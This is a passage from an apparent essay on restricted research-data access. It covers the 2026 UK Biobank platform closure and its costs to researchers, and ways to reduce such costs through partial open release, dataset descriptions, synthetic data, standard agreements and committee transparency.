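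Medical researchers already use a version of this, in which the data's owner runs the analysis and returns the answer. Broes and colleagues warn that it takes a lot of the owner's time, may involve long waits, and gives the requester little control over what the owner runs. This lack of control is serious in an audit, because the company might run the program on a cleaned copy of the data. Reuel and colleagues list verifying training data as a separate open problem, and auditors would need both solved.

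Counts also leave out things that a person would notice. Hong and colleagues had to look at images in CommonPool and search for people online, and an auditor who can see only totals could do neither. A supervised visit to a controlled platform would let the auditor do more, but one more person would then see some personal information.

### The UK Biobank closure

UK Biobank began shutting down its platform at 10.45 am on 23 April 2026 without warning researchers, ending every analysis then running. At 12.15 pm it emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them about the suspension. It said it expected to reopen in the first part of May, which its own committee later called unrealistic.

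Researchers wrote to UK Biobank about missed or threatened thesis deadlines, conference submissions, annual reports and funded-project milestones. Most said they understood the reason for the closure. UK Biobank received 97 messages about the incident by 7 May, compared with 1,182 on ordinary matters. This fairly low count is a poor measure of the damage, because a student who has read that the platform is closed until further notice gains little by writing in about it.

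UK Biobank tried to limit the financial cost. In *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, Collins acknowledged "serious consequences for researchers" and promised not to charge them for storage during the closure or for analyses the closure had interrupted. He later extended all projects and computing credits by six months. But in October the closure passed the six-month mark, exceeding the extension, and UK Biobank can't extend a student's scholarship or a postdoctoral researcher's job. On 14 September one user asked whether researchers could at least continue their analyses without downloading results.

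Researchers with new projects have also had to wait, because UK Biobank stopped accepting their applications and aimed to reopen them in late 2026. It also paused the addition of new data, and the next release should come in the first half of 2027, according to its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026). Researchers can expect closer checks after the platform reopens. Caixin reports that UK Biobank will review the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions.

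Copies that researchers had downloaded in earlier years still worked after the platform closed. About 1,200 projects were still entitled to theirs and could presumably carry on working. The researchers who had moved to the safer system therefore lost the most, which gives others a reason to resist moving. Brain and body imaging researchers had already objected when UK Biobank made its platform the default in 2024, saying it lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank created exemptions in response.

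If the operator of a controlled platform can switch off exports without switching off logins, it can stop a leak while analyses continue. UK Biobank planned to reopen this way, with analysis but no downloads at first, but it did not have reliable enough controls to do so in April. Another operator could build and test such a switch before it needs one. A second approved host would let researchers keep working during a technical failure at the first, though it would also give thieves another target.

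### What can lower the cost

Publishers can often release part of a dataset openly. The Dutch cancer study published the table needed to reproduce its results and restricted only the raw patient records and genomes. A reader can check the calculations the same day, but not how the researchers got from the raw records to the table.

*Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* (Pereira, Gibbs and McGuire, 2014) reports that a considerable number of people agree to open release of their genomic data when they have the choice, and argues that restricting everyone's data fails to respect these people. The Texas pilot and the Personal Genome Project both rely on such volunteers, and the Personal Genome Project tells them it can't guarantee their privacy. People who accept those terms may differ from other patients, so a model trained only on their data could work less well for everyone else.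 The volunteers' relatives, who share much of their DNA, don't get the same choice.

A good public description of a dataset barely reduces participants' privacy and could save applicants months. In the European cancer project, one partner could supply only tumour samples, without the healthy tissue that helps researchers tell a tumour's own mutations from inherited ones. A researcher who can read that in a catalogue needn't apply to find out. Learned and colleagues recommend standard descriptions for this reason, though they draw on their own experience, not a trial.

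Synthetic data is more useful for preparing an analysis than for producing results. In the education study by Ito and others, most analyses gave different results on synthetic records than on real ones, but researchers can still use synthetic records to check whether a program runs. A synthetic copy of UK Biobank would have let students keep writing and testing code during the closure, but not finish their theses.

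Learned and colleagues also recommend standard agreements. If lawyers at the Netherlands Cancer Institute and the applicant's university had already accepted a common text, they could probably cut weeks from the four to six months. UK Biobank already uses the same non-negotiable contract for everyone, which saves argument, but a university can't sign it if a clause conflicts with national law. Dyke and colleagues' registered access would save time earlier, by checking a researcher's status once for many datasets.

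If a committee sets a deadline for its decisions, applicants know when to complain or look elsewhere. No study seems to have measured whether committees with deadlines decide faster, and a committee could meet its deadline by refusing applications it hasn't had time to read. Requiring committees to give reasons for refusals would make that harder.

Giving reasons for a refusal also lets applicants fix the problem. In the surgical study, 11 teams refused to share their data, five because the request lacked ethics approval and three because they didn't understand the project. Applicants could have sought the approval or explained the project better, so as many as eight of the 11 refusals might have been avoidable. Committees could publish how many applications they receive, how long they take to decide and why they refuse, without naming the applicants or revealing anything about the people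 in the data.
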